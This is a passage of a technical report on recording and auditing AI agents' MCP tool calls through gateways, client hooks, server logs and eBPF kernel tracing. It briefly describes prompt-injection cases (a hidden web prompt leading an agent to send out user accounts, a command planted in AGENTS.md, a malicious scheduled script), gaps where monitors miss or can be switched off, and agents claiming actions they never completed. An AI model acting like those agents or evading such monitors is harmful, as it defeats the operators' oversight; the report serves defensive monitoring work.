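| Forward | The client's operator | The client's configuration points to it | Full messages to all the servers behind it |
| Reverse | The server's operator | Clients treat its address as the server's | Full messages to that operator's servers |
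| Transparent | The network's operator | The network diverts the connection | Web traffic only, either headers or full messages |

A wrapper that only copies bytes, such as mcpsnoop, is close to a relay. A forward gateway is usually the best fit for a company that wants to log its own agents' calls to third-party servers. A reverse gateway belongs to the server's operator, so the company would depend on that operator to share the log.

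Gaikwad also surveyed twelve MCP intermediaries in early 2026, including products from Microsoft and Kong. Replacing any one of them with another would require changes to the client's or server's configuration. They handled duplicate tool names, sessions, authentication and failures differently, and none covered more than two of the seven modes. The twelve are a convenience sample that Gaikwad assessed from public documentation and code, and the survey didn't compare their logs. Still, a company that changes gateways should expect some reconfiguration and check that it can still read the old records.

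### Intercepting traffic on the network

Under the technical requirements in Gaikwad's draft, a transparent intermediary that reads only headers can't log all MCP traffic. Gaikwad nevertheless recommends one to anyone who wants to log all of it "without touching clients or servers".

Messages sent over the stdio transport never reach the network, so network equipment can't record them. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) specifies that they travel over the standard streams of a process that the client started. If the server contacts a service on the internet, network equipment may record that connection, but that connection won't contain the MCP messages.

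The other problem is that remote servers normally use HTTPS, which encrypts the headers as well as the body of every request. Equipment between the client and server can log which address a machine contacted and when, but can't read the tool's name.

To read more, the intermediary has to end the client's encrypted connection and open a second one to the server. It can then read the traffic passing between the two connections. It also has to present a certificate in the server's name. The client will reject that certificate unless it trusts the authority that issued it, so a company has to install its own certificate authority on its client machines. The intermediary also becomes a sensitive target because it handles unencrypted access tokens.

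A forward gateway doesn't have to impersonate the server. The client connects to the gateway's own address, so the encrypted connection already ends there.

### What the routing headers show

Before July 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol proposal for the new headers, network equipment had to parse the whole JSON message to find the tool's name. In the Model Context Protocol release post, the otter search now has the method and the name in two headers:

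```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search
```

A gateway can use these lines alone to log that someone called a tool named `search`. It can also record the time, the client and server addresses, and the HTTP status of the reply. An administrator could use this log to count calls or spot unapproved tools.

The request body contains the search term "otters", the request's `id` and the name of the client application. The reply body contains the result, including its `isError` field, so a log that records only headers would normally show a failed tool call as a successful exchange. Tool definitions are also in a reply body, so this kind of log is little help with tool poisoning.

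#### Arguments in headers

A server's author can have particular arguments copied into headers too. The Model Context Protocol specification gives the example of a database tool with two arguments, a region and a query. The tool definition marks the region for copying, so the client adds this line:

```http
Mcp-Param-Region: us-west1
```

A gateway could then log the region without reading the body, but it would have to read the body to log the query, which an investigator would probably want more. The server's author decides which arguments to mark, but can mark only text, whole numbers and true-or-false values. The proposal advises against marking passwords or personal data because network equipment may log them.

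If a tool's name or a copied argument contains characters that are unsafe in a header, such as Chinese text, the client encodes it in Base64, which represents any data with plain letters, digits and a few symbols. A search of the log for the original text would miss the entry unless the value had been decoded first.

#### Can the headers be wrong?

A header copies information from the body, and a faulty or malicious client could send a header that doesn't match. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the body as the source of truth. A server that reads the body must reject a mismatch, but a gateway that reads only headers has to rely on the server to do this. A gateway that also parses the body should check for mismatches itself.

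This safeguard exists only in the newer protocol. The proposal advises intermediaries that enforce header-based rules to reject requests from older versions, which would currently block a lot of legitimate traffic. Most of the remote servers whose version Wang and colleagues could determine still answered only the old handshake. A client using the older protocol with one of these servers doesn't have to send the new headers, so the gateway has to read the request body to get the tool's name.

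#### Reading the reply

Results can be awkward to record because a server may stream its reply, sending progress notices before the final result. A gateway that holds the whole stream until it has finished logging would delay those notices, so it is better to copy each part to the log as it passes.

Over HTTP, a client cancels a call by closing the response stream, without sending the cancellation notice it would send over stdio. A gateway has to log the early disconnection, or an investigator may not be able to tell a cancelled call from one that the server never answered.

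### GitHub's gateway design

GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification*, a draft at version 1.14.0, describes a gateway that can record calls to local servers as well as remote ones. It is part of a project for running agents in automated GitHub workflows, with no person present. The gateway works as follows:

1. At startup, it reads a list of the servers that the agent may use.
2. It writes a new configuration in which every server, local or remote, has a web address on the gateway.
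3. The agent's client uses this configuration, so it sends every MCP request to the gateway.
4. The gateway forwards requests for remote servers over HTTP. For a stdio server, it starts a container on the first request, writes the message to the container's standard input and reads the reply from its standard output.

The operator can turn on tracing, which produces a timed record for each tool call. The required fields are the server, method, tool name and HTTP status. A trace therefore holds roughly the same information as a header-only log, even though the gateway handles the full message.

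GitHub says its own implementation also keeps a log for each server, a combined log and a machine-readable file of JSON-RPC messages. Its documentation for release 0.1.15 adds a file of the tools available from all servers, which could help trace a poisoned tool if it holds the full definitions. The software also has functions that remove secrets and shorten messages before logging, so an operator should check whether long arguments and results are logged in full.

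The agent may not receive exactly what the server returned. For GitHub content, the gateway can remove items whose authors fall below a chosen level of trust. It can also save a large result, by default anything over 512 KB, to a file and send the agent only a description with the file's location. An investigator would need both the message log and that file, and the agent may never have opened the file.

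The specification requires the gateway to start even if the system that collects the traces is unreachable, and a failed export must not interrupt tool calls. For an audit, an operator would therefore need a separate alert for failed exports. The gateway must exit, however, if any of the tool servers fails to start.

#### Do gateways miss local servers?

Intercepting network traffic misses calls to local stdio servers, which are often the ones with access to a user's files. GitHub's gateway can record these calls because it starts the local servers itself, and the agent can reach them only through the gateway, provided that the agent uses the configuration it was given.

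The design also limits what a stdio server can do. A container has its own file system, so the server can open a user's file only if the operator has made it available. This protects the user better than a wrapper does.

But GitHub doesn't allow the gateway to run a server from a plain launch command. Someone has to supply a container image, although a general-purpose image with `npx` will do for many JavaScript servers. A server that controls a program on the user's desktop, such as a browser where the user is logged in, may be hard to move into a container.

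The larger difficulty is controlling the configuration. In an automated workflow, one file determines which servers the agent has. On a laptop, a developer can add a stdio server directly to the host, and the gateway will have no record of it. The objection still applies to developers' own machines unless the company also restricts which servers they can add.

#### What happens beyond the gateway

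A gateway records the call but not what the server does afterwards. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* describes a flaw in Microsoft's Azure MCP Server, fixed in March 2026, that let an attacker supply a malicious web address in place of an Azure resource identifier. The server would then send a request containing its own access token to that address. A gateway that logged arguments would have recorded the address, while one that logged only headers would have recorded what looked like an ordinary call. Neither would have recorded the server's outgoing request.

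#### Whose identity does a gateway record?

GitHub's specification authenticates clients with an API key, and its configuration allows only one key per gateway. The key proves that a client may use the gateway but doesn't distinguish one client from another. This is adequate if each workflow run has its own gateway, since the run then identifies the agent. If a company's staff share a gateway, they need to sign in individually, and Gaikwad recommends OAuth for this.

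How a gateway signs in to other servers also affects those servers' logs. Gaikwad recommends that the gateway hold the servers' credentials and add them to each request, so that clients never handle them. But a server may then receive every employee's requests under the same credential, and only the gateway's log can separate them by employee. The gateway can instead exchange each user's token for a more limited one meant for that server, which can preserve the user's identity in both logs.

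### Hooks inside the host

A hook lets an outside program run before or after a tool call. Claude Code offers such hooks, and Lumen, the monitoring program described earlier, uses them. Wazuh documents three events:

| Event | What the hook receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| `UserPromptSubmit` | The user's typed prompt | Block it |
| `PreToolUse` | The tool and its arguments, before the call | Deny the call or replace the arguments |
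| `PostToolUse` | The tool's result, before the model reads it | Withhold or rewrite the result |

Client hooks can record the user's request together with the calls that followed, which a gateway ordinarily can't do. They can also record calls to Claude Code's built-in tools, such as those for running commands and fetching web pages. Hooks run on the host's side of the connection, so they can record an MCP call whether the server uses stdio or HTTP.

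An entry from the `PreToolUse` hook shows only that the model requested a call, because the hook can still deny it. A log also needs an entry from the `PostToolUse` hook to show what the tool returned. The tool has already run by then, so withholding the result protects the model but doesn't unsend an email or restore a deleted file.

Lumen's hook skips images and PDFs in results, so it would miss the image attacks that succeeded most often in Hao and Tan's tests. Hooks also don't receive the model's replies. Claude Desktop's Code tab uses the same hooks as Claude Code, but its ordinary chat and its Cowork feature do not. A company with several hosts would have to check whether each one has similar hooks.

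#### A hook that recorded no results

In version 2.7.0 and earlier, Lumen's agent looked for tool results in a field that Claude Code doesn't send, so the installed `PostToolUse` hook inspected and recorded nothing. Wazuh's documentation doesn't give the number of affected installations or explain how the fault was discovered.

Lumen's hook had another silent failure on Windows machines without Git for Windows. Claude Code passed the hook's command to PowerShell, which couldn't run a line that began with a quoted path, so the hook never started even though the settings listed it. Newer versions avoid this by passing the program and its arguments separately.

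Operators can test logging by calling a harmless tool that returns a unique phrase, then searching the log for that phrase. This is better than checking the settings, which would have missed both faults. The test should cover every kind of tool that matters, including an MCP tool, and operators should repeat it after each update to the host or the logger. An automatic alert for calls without recorded results would also have caught the field error, as long as the calls still reached the log.

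Lumen's hook also fails open. If it can't interpret the data from Claude Code, it lets the action proceed and reports the problem on its error channel. Unless someone collects those errors, a change in Claude Code's data format could leave a gap in the log that nobody notices.

Users can change the hooks in their own settings files, and so can programs running under their accounts. An administrator can instead register Lumen's hook in Claude Code's enterprise policy file, which overrides user settings and applies to everyone on the machine. Each Lumen record includes the type of client, such as the command-line program or Claude Desktop's Code tab. The hook runs on the user's machine, so a logger could also record the user's account name.

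### Logging in the server's code

A tool server's developer can log calls in the server's code, which has access to each call's arguments and result. These logs can differ considerably from one server to another.

#### AWS

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) MCP server lets agents work with a customer's cloud account. It sends its records to CloudTrail, the service that logs activity in those accounts. A sample entry in the AWS documentation contains an exact copy of the request's parameters, the response, the duration and the cloud resource involved.

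Each entry also records the caller's AWS credentials and IP address, and shows whether the call came from a named user, a temporary role or another AWS service. If the user signed in through OAuth, an investigator can also connect the call to that sign-in. An agent using a developer's role appears under that role, but the entry shows that the request came through the MCP server.

AWS creates these entries and can deliver them to the customer's own storage. This gives the customer much better access than to most third-party servers' logs, though AWS still chooses what the entries contain. AWS states that recent events are visible without any setup, but the sample is labelled as a data event, a category that CloudTrail normally leaves out unless the customer selects it. Customers should therefore check that a test call appears. The documented coverage is also limited to tools that require authentication.

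Matching this log with others takes care because tool names can differ. A tool that the client lists as `aws___retrieve_skill` appears in CloudTrail as `retrieve_skill`. Gateways that combine servers can cause the same problem, because they may add a prefix to distinguish two tools called `create_issue`. CloudTrail entries also arrive in no particular order, so an investigator has to sort them by time to reconstruct a sequence of calls.

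#### Zscaler

The security company Zscaler provides a server through which agents can manage its products. Logging is off by default, but when an operator turns it on, the server writes two log lines for each call. In an example from Zscaler's *Tool-Call Audit Logging*, the first line contains the name of a tool that lists locations and the arguments the tool received. The second records that the call succeeded, took 342 milliseconds and returned 15 items.

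Zscaler leaves full results out of the log to keep it short, so an investigator could learn, for example, that the agent received 15 locations, but not which ones. The documented fields also don't include the caller's identity or a request identifier.

The server hides an argument's value in the log if the argument's name contains "password", "secret", "token", "key" or "credential". This check would also hide the value of a harmless argument called `keyword`, but it would not hide a password typed into a rule's description.

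By default, the lines go to the server's error channel. A host may ignore that channel when it runs a stdio server, so the operator should send the log to a file or a central system. Whoever runs the server controls this log and can turn it on or off without a restart, so a missing entry is hard to interpret without a record of when logging was on.

#### MCP's own logging messages

MCP also has a logging feature that lets a server send messages to the client. These messages contain whatever the server's author chose to report, so they help with debugging but are not an independent audit record. The July 2026 revision deprecated the feature. It will keep working for at least a year, but the MCP project advises against using it in new software.

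### Choosing where to record

This table compares the records. The row for a forward gateway describes what a company could build, and the others describe documented products.

| Record | Who controls it | Identity | Arguments and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's forward gateway | The company | Each user, if users sign in individually | Both, if the gateway logs message bodies |
| GitHub's gateway traces | Whoever runs the workflow | None in the required fields | Neither in the required fields |
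| Lumen's Claude Code hook | The user, or an administrator through the policy file | The type of client; a logger could add the user's account | Receives arguments and text results after version 2.7.0 |
| AWS server log | AWS creates it; the customer can keep a copy | AWS credentials and internet address | Both |
| Zscaler server log | Whoever runs the server | None among the documented fields | Arguments with some values hidden; only a summary of results |

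Dumbris (2026), in *Why MCP Gateways and Runtime Hooks Are Complementary, Not Competing*, recommends using both gateways and hooks. Some security writers argue for hooks instead of gateways because a gateway concentrates credentials in one place and lacks the agent's context, and Dumbris accepts that these are real problems. The article is on a gateway maker's blog, and its conclusion suits the publisher, but it is mostly right about logging. A hook can record the prompt and calls to built-in tools, while a gateway can cover several hosts and keep its log off the user's machine.

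Running both a gateway and client hooks costs more and duplicates private data, so it makes sense mainly where agents can do serious damage. For automated agents in a company-controlled environment, I would start with a gateway that runs the local servers and records full messages. On developers' laptops, an administrator-controlled hook is likely to miss less than a gateway, if the host supports one.

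A server's log is most useful for checking the other records. If CloudTrail contains an MCP call that is missing from the company's gateway log, either the gateway failed to record it or the agent reached AWS by another route.

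## What does tracing in the operating system add?

A log of MCP messages records the agent's request and the server's answer, but not what the server did in between. Anand's 2026 conference slides, *Auditing MCP Tool Calls at the Kernel Level*, give the example of a tool that reads the file the agent asked for and also opens the machine's list of user accounts. The application's log would show only a successful call.

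If the server runs on the user's own machine, it needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and connect to the network. It requests each of these actions through a *system call*. Kernel tracing records these calls, whatever the server's author chose to log.

### How eBPF works

On Linux, tracing tools usually rely on eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel without changing the kernel's own code. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes the main parts. A tracer loads its program, and the kernel rejects the program if it might run forever or read memory it shouldn't. The tracer then attaches the program to a point in the kernel, such as the code that opens files. Whenever a process reaches that point, the program runs and can record the process, the file and the time. An ordinary program outside the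 kernel collects these records and writes the log. The eBPF program can also keep tables in kernel memory, for example a list of the processes that belong to an agent.

Tracing in the operating system doesn't require changes to the host, the server or any configuration file. Unlike a wrapper, a tracer that covers the whole machine can therefore record a server that a developer has just added.

Trail of Bits' *Pitfalls of relying on eBPF for security monitoring (and some solutions)* (2023) warns that eBPF, which is mainly a tool for networking and debugging, was not designed for security monitoring. The monitoring company Datadog, which has spent five years on an eBPF security product, reports probes that silently fail and programs that work on one kernel version but break on another. Operators should therefore make a test call after each kernel update, as they should with client hooks.

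### How a tracer reads MCP messages

Ilgayev's *MCPSpy* is an open-source tracer made for MCP. For stdio messages, it attaches to the two kernel functions that carry out reads and writes, picks out text that looks like JSON, and pairs each write with its read to identify the sender and receiver.

Messages to remote servers are harder to read because they normally travel over HTTPS. The client's own process encrypts them, usually with a shared library such as OpenSSL. The tutorial *Monitoring Claude Code HTTPS Traffic with eBPF* explains that a program passes plain text to `SSL_write`, which encrypts it, and gets decrypted text back from `SSL_read`. An eBPF program can attach to these functions too and copy the plain text. Unlike a gateway that intercepts network traffic, it doesn't need a certificate in the server's name. But whoever sets it up must know which encryption library the client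 uses, and programs written in Go or Java often don't use OpenSSL.

In MCPSpy's format, the otter search would produce a record like this (the values are invented):

```json
{
  "timestamp": "2026-11-20T09:14:02.310Z",
  "transport_type": "stdio",
  "stdio_transport": {
    "from_pid": 4101,
    "from_comm": "my-app",
    "to_pid": 4107,
    "to_comm": "node"
  },
  "type": "request",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
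  "params": { "name": "search", "arguments": { "q": "otters" } },
  "raw": "{...}"
}
```

The two `pid` fields hold process IDs, the numbers the operating system uses to identify running programs. MCPSpy's sample record for HTTP traffic doesn't have these fields, so it would be harder to tell which program made the call.

Alex Ilgayev introduced MCPSpy in August 2025. The first version couldn't read encrypted traffic, according to *Monitoring MCP Traffic Using eBPF* (2025), a summary of the announcement. The current documentation describes support for encrypted traffic but lists other limits. MCPSpy ignores stdio messages larger than 16 KB and can't reassemble a message that a program sends in several pieces. A long list of tools can easily exceed 16 KB, so the log may lack some servers' tool definitions. MCPSpy identifies each stdio channel by a number that is unique only within one file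 system, so it could in theory confuse two channels, though Ilgayev considers this rare. It also needs root, the Linux account with full control of the machine, and kernel version 5.15 or later.

Larger projects have begun to offer similar features. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for standardising monitoring data, added support for MCP to its eBPF tool in version 0.9.0.

MCPSpy records only MCP messages, so it can replace a wrapper but does not record the server's other activity. Recording system calls would not always reveal that activity either. The postmark-mcp server had a legitimate reason to contact Postmark, so a list of its network connections would probably have looked normal. The attacker's email address was inside the server's request to Postmark. A tracer could have copied that request before it was encrypted, but only if it kept text other than MCP messages.

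### AgentSight

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tries to connect a model's decisions with what the machine then did. It uses eBPF to collect the decrypted traffic between the agent and its model, which includes the model's tool calls. It also records system events, such as opening a file, starting a program or making a network connection. To keep the number of events manageable, it follows only the agent's process and its descendants.

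AgentSight then uses three clues to match events with model responses:

- **Process family:** whether the process that acted descends from the agent.
- **Timing:** whether the event followed a model response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** whether a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

A second language model reads the combined record and reports anything suspicious.

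The researchers describe three case studies. In the first, they asked an agent to download and build a software project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence, recording 521 events and merging them into 37. The second model classified it as an attack. In the second case, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same faulty arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the third, six coding agents worked together, and the researchers found from 3,153 merged events that some agents were waiting for files that others had locked.

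These cases show that the method can work, but the paper doesn't report how often it misses attacks or raises false alarms. The researchers also built the attack themselves.

The AgentSight paper reports tests of Claude Code on a Linux server with and without AgentSight, run three times for each of three tasks. AgentSight increased the time needed to study a code repository by 3.4%, to write code by 4.9% and to compile a repository by 0.4%. The paper's claim of less than 3% overhead refers to the average across the three tasks, which is 2.9%.

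### AgentLoupe

An agent's action can have effects long after the agent has finished. For example, an agent might write a script and schedule it to run every hour. The system's scheduler starts the script, so its process doesn't descend from the agent, and an hour is far longer than AgentSight's timing window. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that AgentSight can't connect the script's actions to the model response behind them.

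AgentLoupe's solution is to attach a label to everything the agent touches. It reads the decrypted model traffic and gives each new prompt a number. The process that sent the prompt carries that number as its label, and the label then spreads by fixed rules:

1. A new process inherits the label of the process that started it.
2. When a labelled process writes to a file, the file gets the label.
3. A process that later opens or runs the file gets the label from it.
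4. Labels also pass through network sockets, the endpoints that programs use to exchange data, from the sender to the receiver.

In the scheduling example, AgentLoupe keeps the script's label in kernel memory after the agent has finished. When the scheduler runs the script, the new process takes on the label, and each recorded action includes the number of the original prompt.

Labels could spread until they cover most of the machine. To limit this, AgentLoupe gives every independent prompt a new number and records a link to the old number. If an agent opens a labelled file and then receives a new request from its user, the two chains of events stay separate, but an investigator can still follow the connection.

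The researchers tested AgentLoupe on two attacks. In the first, the scheduled script gave an attacker remote control of the machine. AgentLoupe produced 165 log entries and traced the later connection back to the original request. In the second, one session planted a command in `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, and a later session ran it. AgentLoupe produced 126 entries and linked the two sessions through the file.

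Bao and colleagues' criticism of AgentSight is convincing given AgentSight's design, but they don't report running it on these two attacks, and they list that comparison as future work. They also haven't measured how often AgentLoupe creates a false link or misses a real one. Until someone measures these errors, an investigator should check the events behind a label before relying on it.

In five runs of each task with Claude Code on a four-core Linux machine, AgentLoupe added 4.5% to the time for studying a repository, 8.0% for writing code and 7.7% for compiling, an average of 6.7%. With label spreading switched off, the added time was between −0.1% and 3.1%, so label spreading caused most of the added time in the writing and compiling tasks. The negative figure must be ordinary variation between runs, which suggests that differences of about a percentage point mean little.

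### Agent-Warden

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also follows an agent's influence through files, but without reading any model traffic. The program first marks the agent's process. The mark then passes from a process to its children and to any file it writes, and from a file to any process that reads it. Renaming a file doesn't remove the mark. When a marked child process ends, the program treats its parent as influenced by it, so that very short-lived helpers don't drop out of the record.

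For each event in which influence passes from *u* to *v*, the update is simply

mark(*v*) ← mark(*v*) OR mark(*u*)

where each mark is 0 or 1. A process or file that has been marked stays marked. Agent-Warden makes the update only after the operation succeeds, so a refused attempt to read a file doesn't create a link.

The program can store the marks in a table indexed by process ID, which works on older kernels. But Linux reuses these IDs, so the program has to delete old entries promptly or a new process could be given an earlier process's mark. The program can also attach each mark to the kernel's own record of the process or file, and the kernel then deletes both together.

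In the main test, an agent started a prepared script that wrote a file and renamed it. An unrelated monitoring script on the same machine then read the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the expected chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two storage methods and two processor types. Langfuse, a service that records what an agent application reports about itself, had no record of the monitoring script's part. Because the researchers had prepared the chain, the test shows that Agent-Warden follows its rules reliably, but not how accurate those rules are when an agent does unplanned work.

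The published version doesn't track network connections, so it couldn't show where a server had sent a file. Its file marks disappear when the machine restarts and may disappear earlier if memory runs short. A mark records only that something is connected with the agent, and doesn't identify a prompt or a tool call.

### Comparing the overhead

| System | What the researchers timed | Repetitions | Added time |
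|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight, by Zheng and colleagues | Three Claude Code tasks | 3 | 0.4% to 4.9% |
| AgentSight, by Bao and colleagues | Three similar tasks on another machine | 5 | 1.7% to 4.5% |
| AgentLoupe | The same tasks and machine as the row above | 5 | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | 1,000 cycles of starting programs and handling files, without a model | 90 | 0.2% to 3.5% |

Only the two middle rows compare systems on the same tasks and the same machine. In those rows, AgentLoupe added more overhead than AgentSight on two tasks and the same amount on the third, but it also did more.

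The other figures depend heavily on the test. An agent spends much of its time waiting for its model, and a slow reply can hide the overhead of tracing or be mistaken for it. Agent-Warden's test avoided this problem because it had no model to wait for, but it also didn't include reading encrypted traffic. Its lowest result, 0.2%, had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, so it can't be distinguished from zero. *ActPlane* (2026) reports 1.9% to 8.4%, but for an eBPF system that blocks actions as well as tracing them. None of these tests timed a busy MCP server, so an organisation would have to measure that itself.

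Tracing with eBPF still seems to add much less overhead than repeatedly checking which processes are running. In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) tested a collector that uses repeated checks and can also run on Windows and macOS. It increased the running time of three Linux workloads with heavy file and process activity by between 62.3% and 408.8%. It also missed short-lived programs. When it checked every 20 milliseconds, it detected a process lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 runs, and when it checked every half second, it never detected the process.

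### Which call caused the event?

A system event has a process ID but not the `id` of the MCP request that caused it. A stdio server usually handles many calls in the same process, so the process ID doesn't show which call made the server open a file.

Anand proposes having the server record the current request's `id` next to its own process ID when it starts work. Any program the server launches then inherits the link. This should work if the server handles one call at a time or starts a new process for each. If one process handles two calls at once, a single entry can't tell them apart. The method also relies on the server to record the `id` correctly, so it is a weak basis for investigating a server that someone else wrote.

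Without the server's help, a tracer has to infer the link from times and arguments. Wong and Chen's program looks for a process that matches a command the agent requested, by default within three seconds, and makes no link if it finds more than one candidate. This rule is sensible, but it can still produce a wrong link. In one of their tests, the collector had missed the real process, so the program linked the call to a similar one, which was the only candidate left. A wrong link could lead an investigator to blame the wrong agent or server.

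Even a correct link can be hard to interpret. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a search through every file on a machine, which opens files containing secrets whether or not anyone uses their contents. The paper calls this a fundamental limitation of monitoring by system calls. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) points out that the kernel also has no information about the user's request, so it can't distinguish a file the user wanted the agent to read from one the user didn't. An investigator also needs the message log or the host's transcript.

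### Where kernel tracing works

Loading a tracer requires administrator rights, though Anand notes that newer Linux kernels have a narrower permission for eBPF that can replace full root access. The narrower permission reduces the danger if someone takes over the tracer, but a tracer that reads text before encryption still handles passwords and private messages, possibly from programs unrelated to agents.

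MCPSpy runs only on Linux, and AgentSight, AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden were tested only on Linux. These tools suit agents on company servers better than agents on the Windows or macOS laptops that many developers use.

For a remote third-party server, a tracer on the user's machine can record the connection and perhaps the decrypted messages. It can't record which files the server opened or where it sent the data, because another machine's kernel handled those actions. Wong and Chen state this limit for remote MCP servers. Kernel tracing therefore adds the most for third-party stdio servers, which run on the user's machine.

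A tracer can also disturb the programs it observes. Release notes published by Coralogix (2026), a monitoring company, list faults that OpenTelemetry's developers fixed in their eBPF tool. One could insert tracking data into an unrelated encrypted connection and break it. Another could copy unrelated kernel memory into the records.

### Can anyone alter the records?

Zheng and colleagues call AgentSight's data collection points tamper-proof. Anand goes further, saying an MCP server can neither detect nor disable the eBPF programs that monitor it. Neither source reports testing these claims, which hold only under certain conditions.

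*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that requires a trustworthy kernel and a monitoring program that an administrator installs under a separate account, outside the agent's family of processes. An agent or stdio server with only an ordinary user's permissions then can't switch the tracer off, which is an advantage over a wrapper or a hook in the user's own settings. The advantage disappears if the agent has root access.

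The records also need protection after they leave the kernel. Anand describes the buffer that carries them as append-only, but this doesn't protect the file where they end up. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that an attacker who gains root can change logs in memory and on disk. Their eBPF logger, Nitro, computes a cryptographic tag as it records each event and immediately replaces the secret key it used. An attacker who takes over the machine later can't recover the old keys, so any change to the earlier records is detectable. The tags reveal tampering but don't prevent it, and a separate trusted machine has to check them.

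Records can also go missing without any tampering. When Zhao and colleagues tested several loggers under heavy load, the existing loggers lost between 31% and 98% of events, while Nitro lost almost none. A tracer meant for investigations should therefore count the events it drops and include that number in the log.

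## What should the log contain, and how can it be kept trustworthy and private?

Wherever an organisation records tool calls, how useful the log is to an investigator depends on which fields each entry has and whether anyone could have changed them. The organisation also has to protect the private data in the entries.

### The otter search as a log record

Here is one possible record of the otter search. The values are invented, except for the trace identifier, which comes from an example in the MCP specification.

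```json
{
  "record_format": "1",
  "time": "2026-11-20T09:14:02.310Z",
  "user": "employee-104",
  "agent": { "application": "my-app 1.0", "conversation": "c-7731" },
  "server": { "configured_as": "article-archive", "reported_version": "2.4.1" },
  "tool": "search",
  "definition_digest": "sha256:5b1e...",
  "arguments": { "q": "otters" },
  "result": "2 articles: River otters return; How sea otters use stones",
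  "duration_ms": 42,
  "outcome": { "executed": true, "ok": true },
  "request_id": 1,
  "trace_id": "0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c"
}
```

| Field | Question it helps to answer | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Did the call happen before or after the server changed? | The logger's clock |
| User | For whom was the agent working? | A sign-in at a gateway, or the account on the machine |
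| Agent | Which application and conversation made the call? | The host |
| Server | Who received the data? | The configuration entry or web address |
| Tool | What kind of action did the model request? | The request |
| Definition digest | What had the model read about the tool? | The tool definition |
| Arguments | What exactly did the server receive? | The request |
| Result | What text came back to the model? | The reply |
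| Duration | Was the server unusually slow? | The times of the request and reply |
| Outcome | Did the tool run, and did it report success? | The reply, or its absence |
| Trace identifier | Which other calls belong to the same task? | The host |

The log should identify each server by something the operator controls, such as the launch command or web address in the configuration, as well as by the name and version number the server reports. Clients and servers supply their own names and version numbers, and Model Context Protocol advises against relying on them for security because nothing in the protocol verifies them. A copycat such as postmark-mcp can report the name of the genuine product.

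A version number for the tool definition is harder to get. The sample record in Chi's *What a real MCP audit trail for tool calls looks like*, a post on the blog of the MCP software company Archestra, has a field for it with the value `v3`, but a server's author can reword a description without changing any number. A digest, or hash, of the definition changes whenever the text does. Each log entry can include the digest to identify the definition that applied, so the log needs only one full copy of each definition. Because a client can keep using a saved tool list, the logger should record the definition the client had at the time of the call, even if the server has a newer one.

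Each log entry needs its own number, because a request's `id` has to be unique only among the sender's unanswered requests, and many calls in one day could have the `id` 1. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol requires the client to send a call again under a new `id` if a remote server's response stream breaks, according to the protocol's change list. The log would then have two entries for one intended action, and the tool may have run twice.

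Chi recommends two more fields. One holds the last few turns of the conversation and the prompt that led to the call, so an investigator can work out why the agent made it. Normally, only the host or a hook can supply this. The other is a "replay key", a hash of the tool, its input and its schema version, for rerunning the call on a test system. The hash can match identical calls, but a tester needs the stored arguments to rerun one. If the logger removed an API key from them, the rerun won't be exact.

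### Recording the outcome

A single "success" field would hide differences that matter in an investigation. Epistemic Guard, Maxwell's wrapper, records the four outcomes described earlier with two true-or-false values, `executed` and `ok`. These values are the same whether the tool reported a failure or the server crashed during the call, so the log also includes an error code, which is `mcp_tool_error` for a reported failure and `mcp_server_eof` for a crash.

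Suppose the tool sends email. If the server rejected the request because an argument was missing, no email went out. If the server crashed after receiving the request, an investigator has to check the email provider's log to find out whether the email went out.

The wrapper mainly relies on four standard JSON-RPC error codes to identify calls that a server rejected. To be cautious, it records most other errors as `executed`. The July 2026 revision defines some new codes, including one for an unsupported protocol version. Under Maxwell's published rules, a call that failed with that code would apparently be recorded as executed, even though the tool never ran. This is safer than recording an executed call as rejected, but it could exaggerate how much an agent did.

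Some calls fit none of the four outcomes. A user may cancel a call, or the server may reply that it needs more input to finish. A log should have separate values for these, because in either case the tool may already have done part of its work.

Accurate outcomes also let a program check an agent's closing message. Epistemic Guard uses a small language model to find claims of completed actions in the message, then looks for a successful call that supports each one. Maxwell tested this on 60 replies from two open-weight models whose calls had gone through the wrapper. The program flagged 25 of the 26 replies with unsupported claims, but also 13 of the 34 sound ones. Six of the false alarms involved tool names that the program didn't recognise, and seven involved sentences of the form "attempted X, but failed". A flag is a reason to read the log, but with this many false alarms it doesn't prove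 that the agent misreported its work.

### OpenTelemetry's names for the fields

If every logger chose its own field names, a company with several of them would struggle to search their logs together. OpenTelemetry, the monitoring project mentioned in the previous section, publishes *semantic conventions*, which are standard names for this kind of data. It represents an operation as a *span*, a record with a start time, an end time and a set of named attributes. The otter search would have attributes like these:

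| Attribute | Value for the otter search |
|---|---|
| `mcp.method.name` | `tools/call` |
| `mcp.protocol.version` | `2026-07-28` |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `search` |
| `jsonrpc.request.id` | `1` |
| `error.type` | Absent, because the call succeeded |

`error.type` would be `tool_error` if the tool had failed, or the JSON-RPC error's code if the server had returned one. The conventions therefore distinguish a failed tool from a faulty request, much as Epistemic Guard does.

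These names may still change. The database company Greptime (2026) reports that the MCP conventions first appeared in version 1.39 and still had the status "Development" in May 2026. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June, and according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), that repository had no official release as of August 21. The old list, OpenTelemetry's *MCP*, now marks every attribute as moved.

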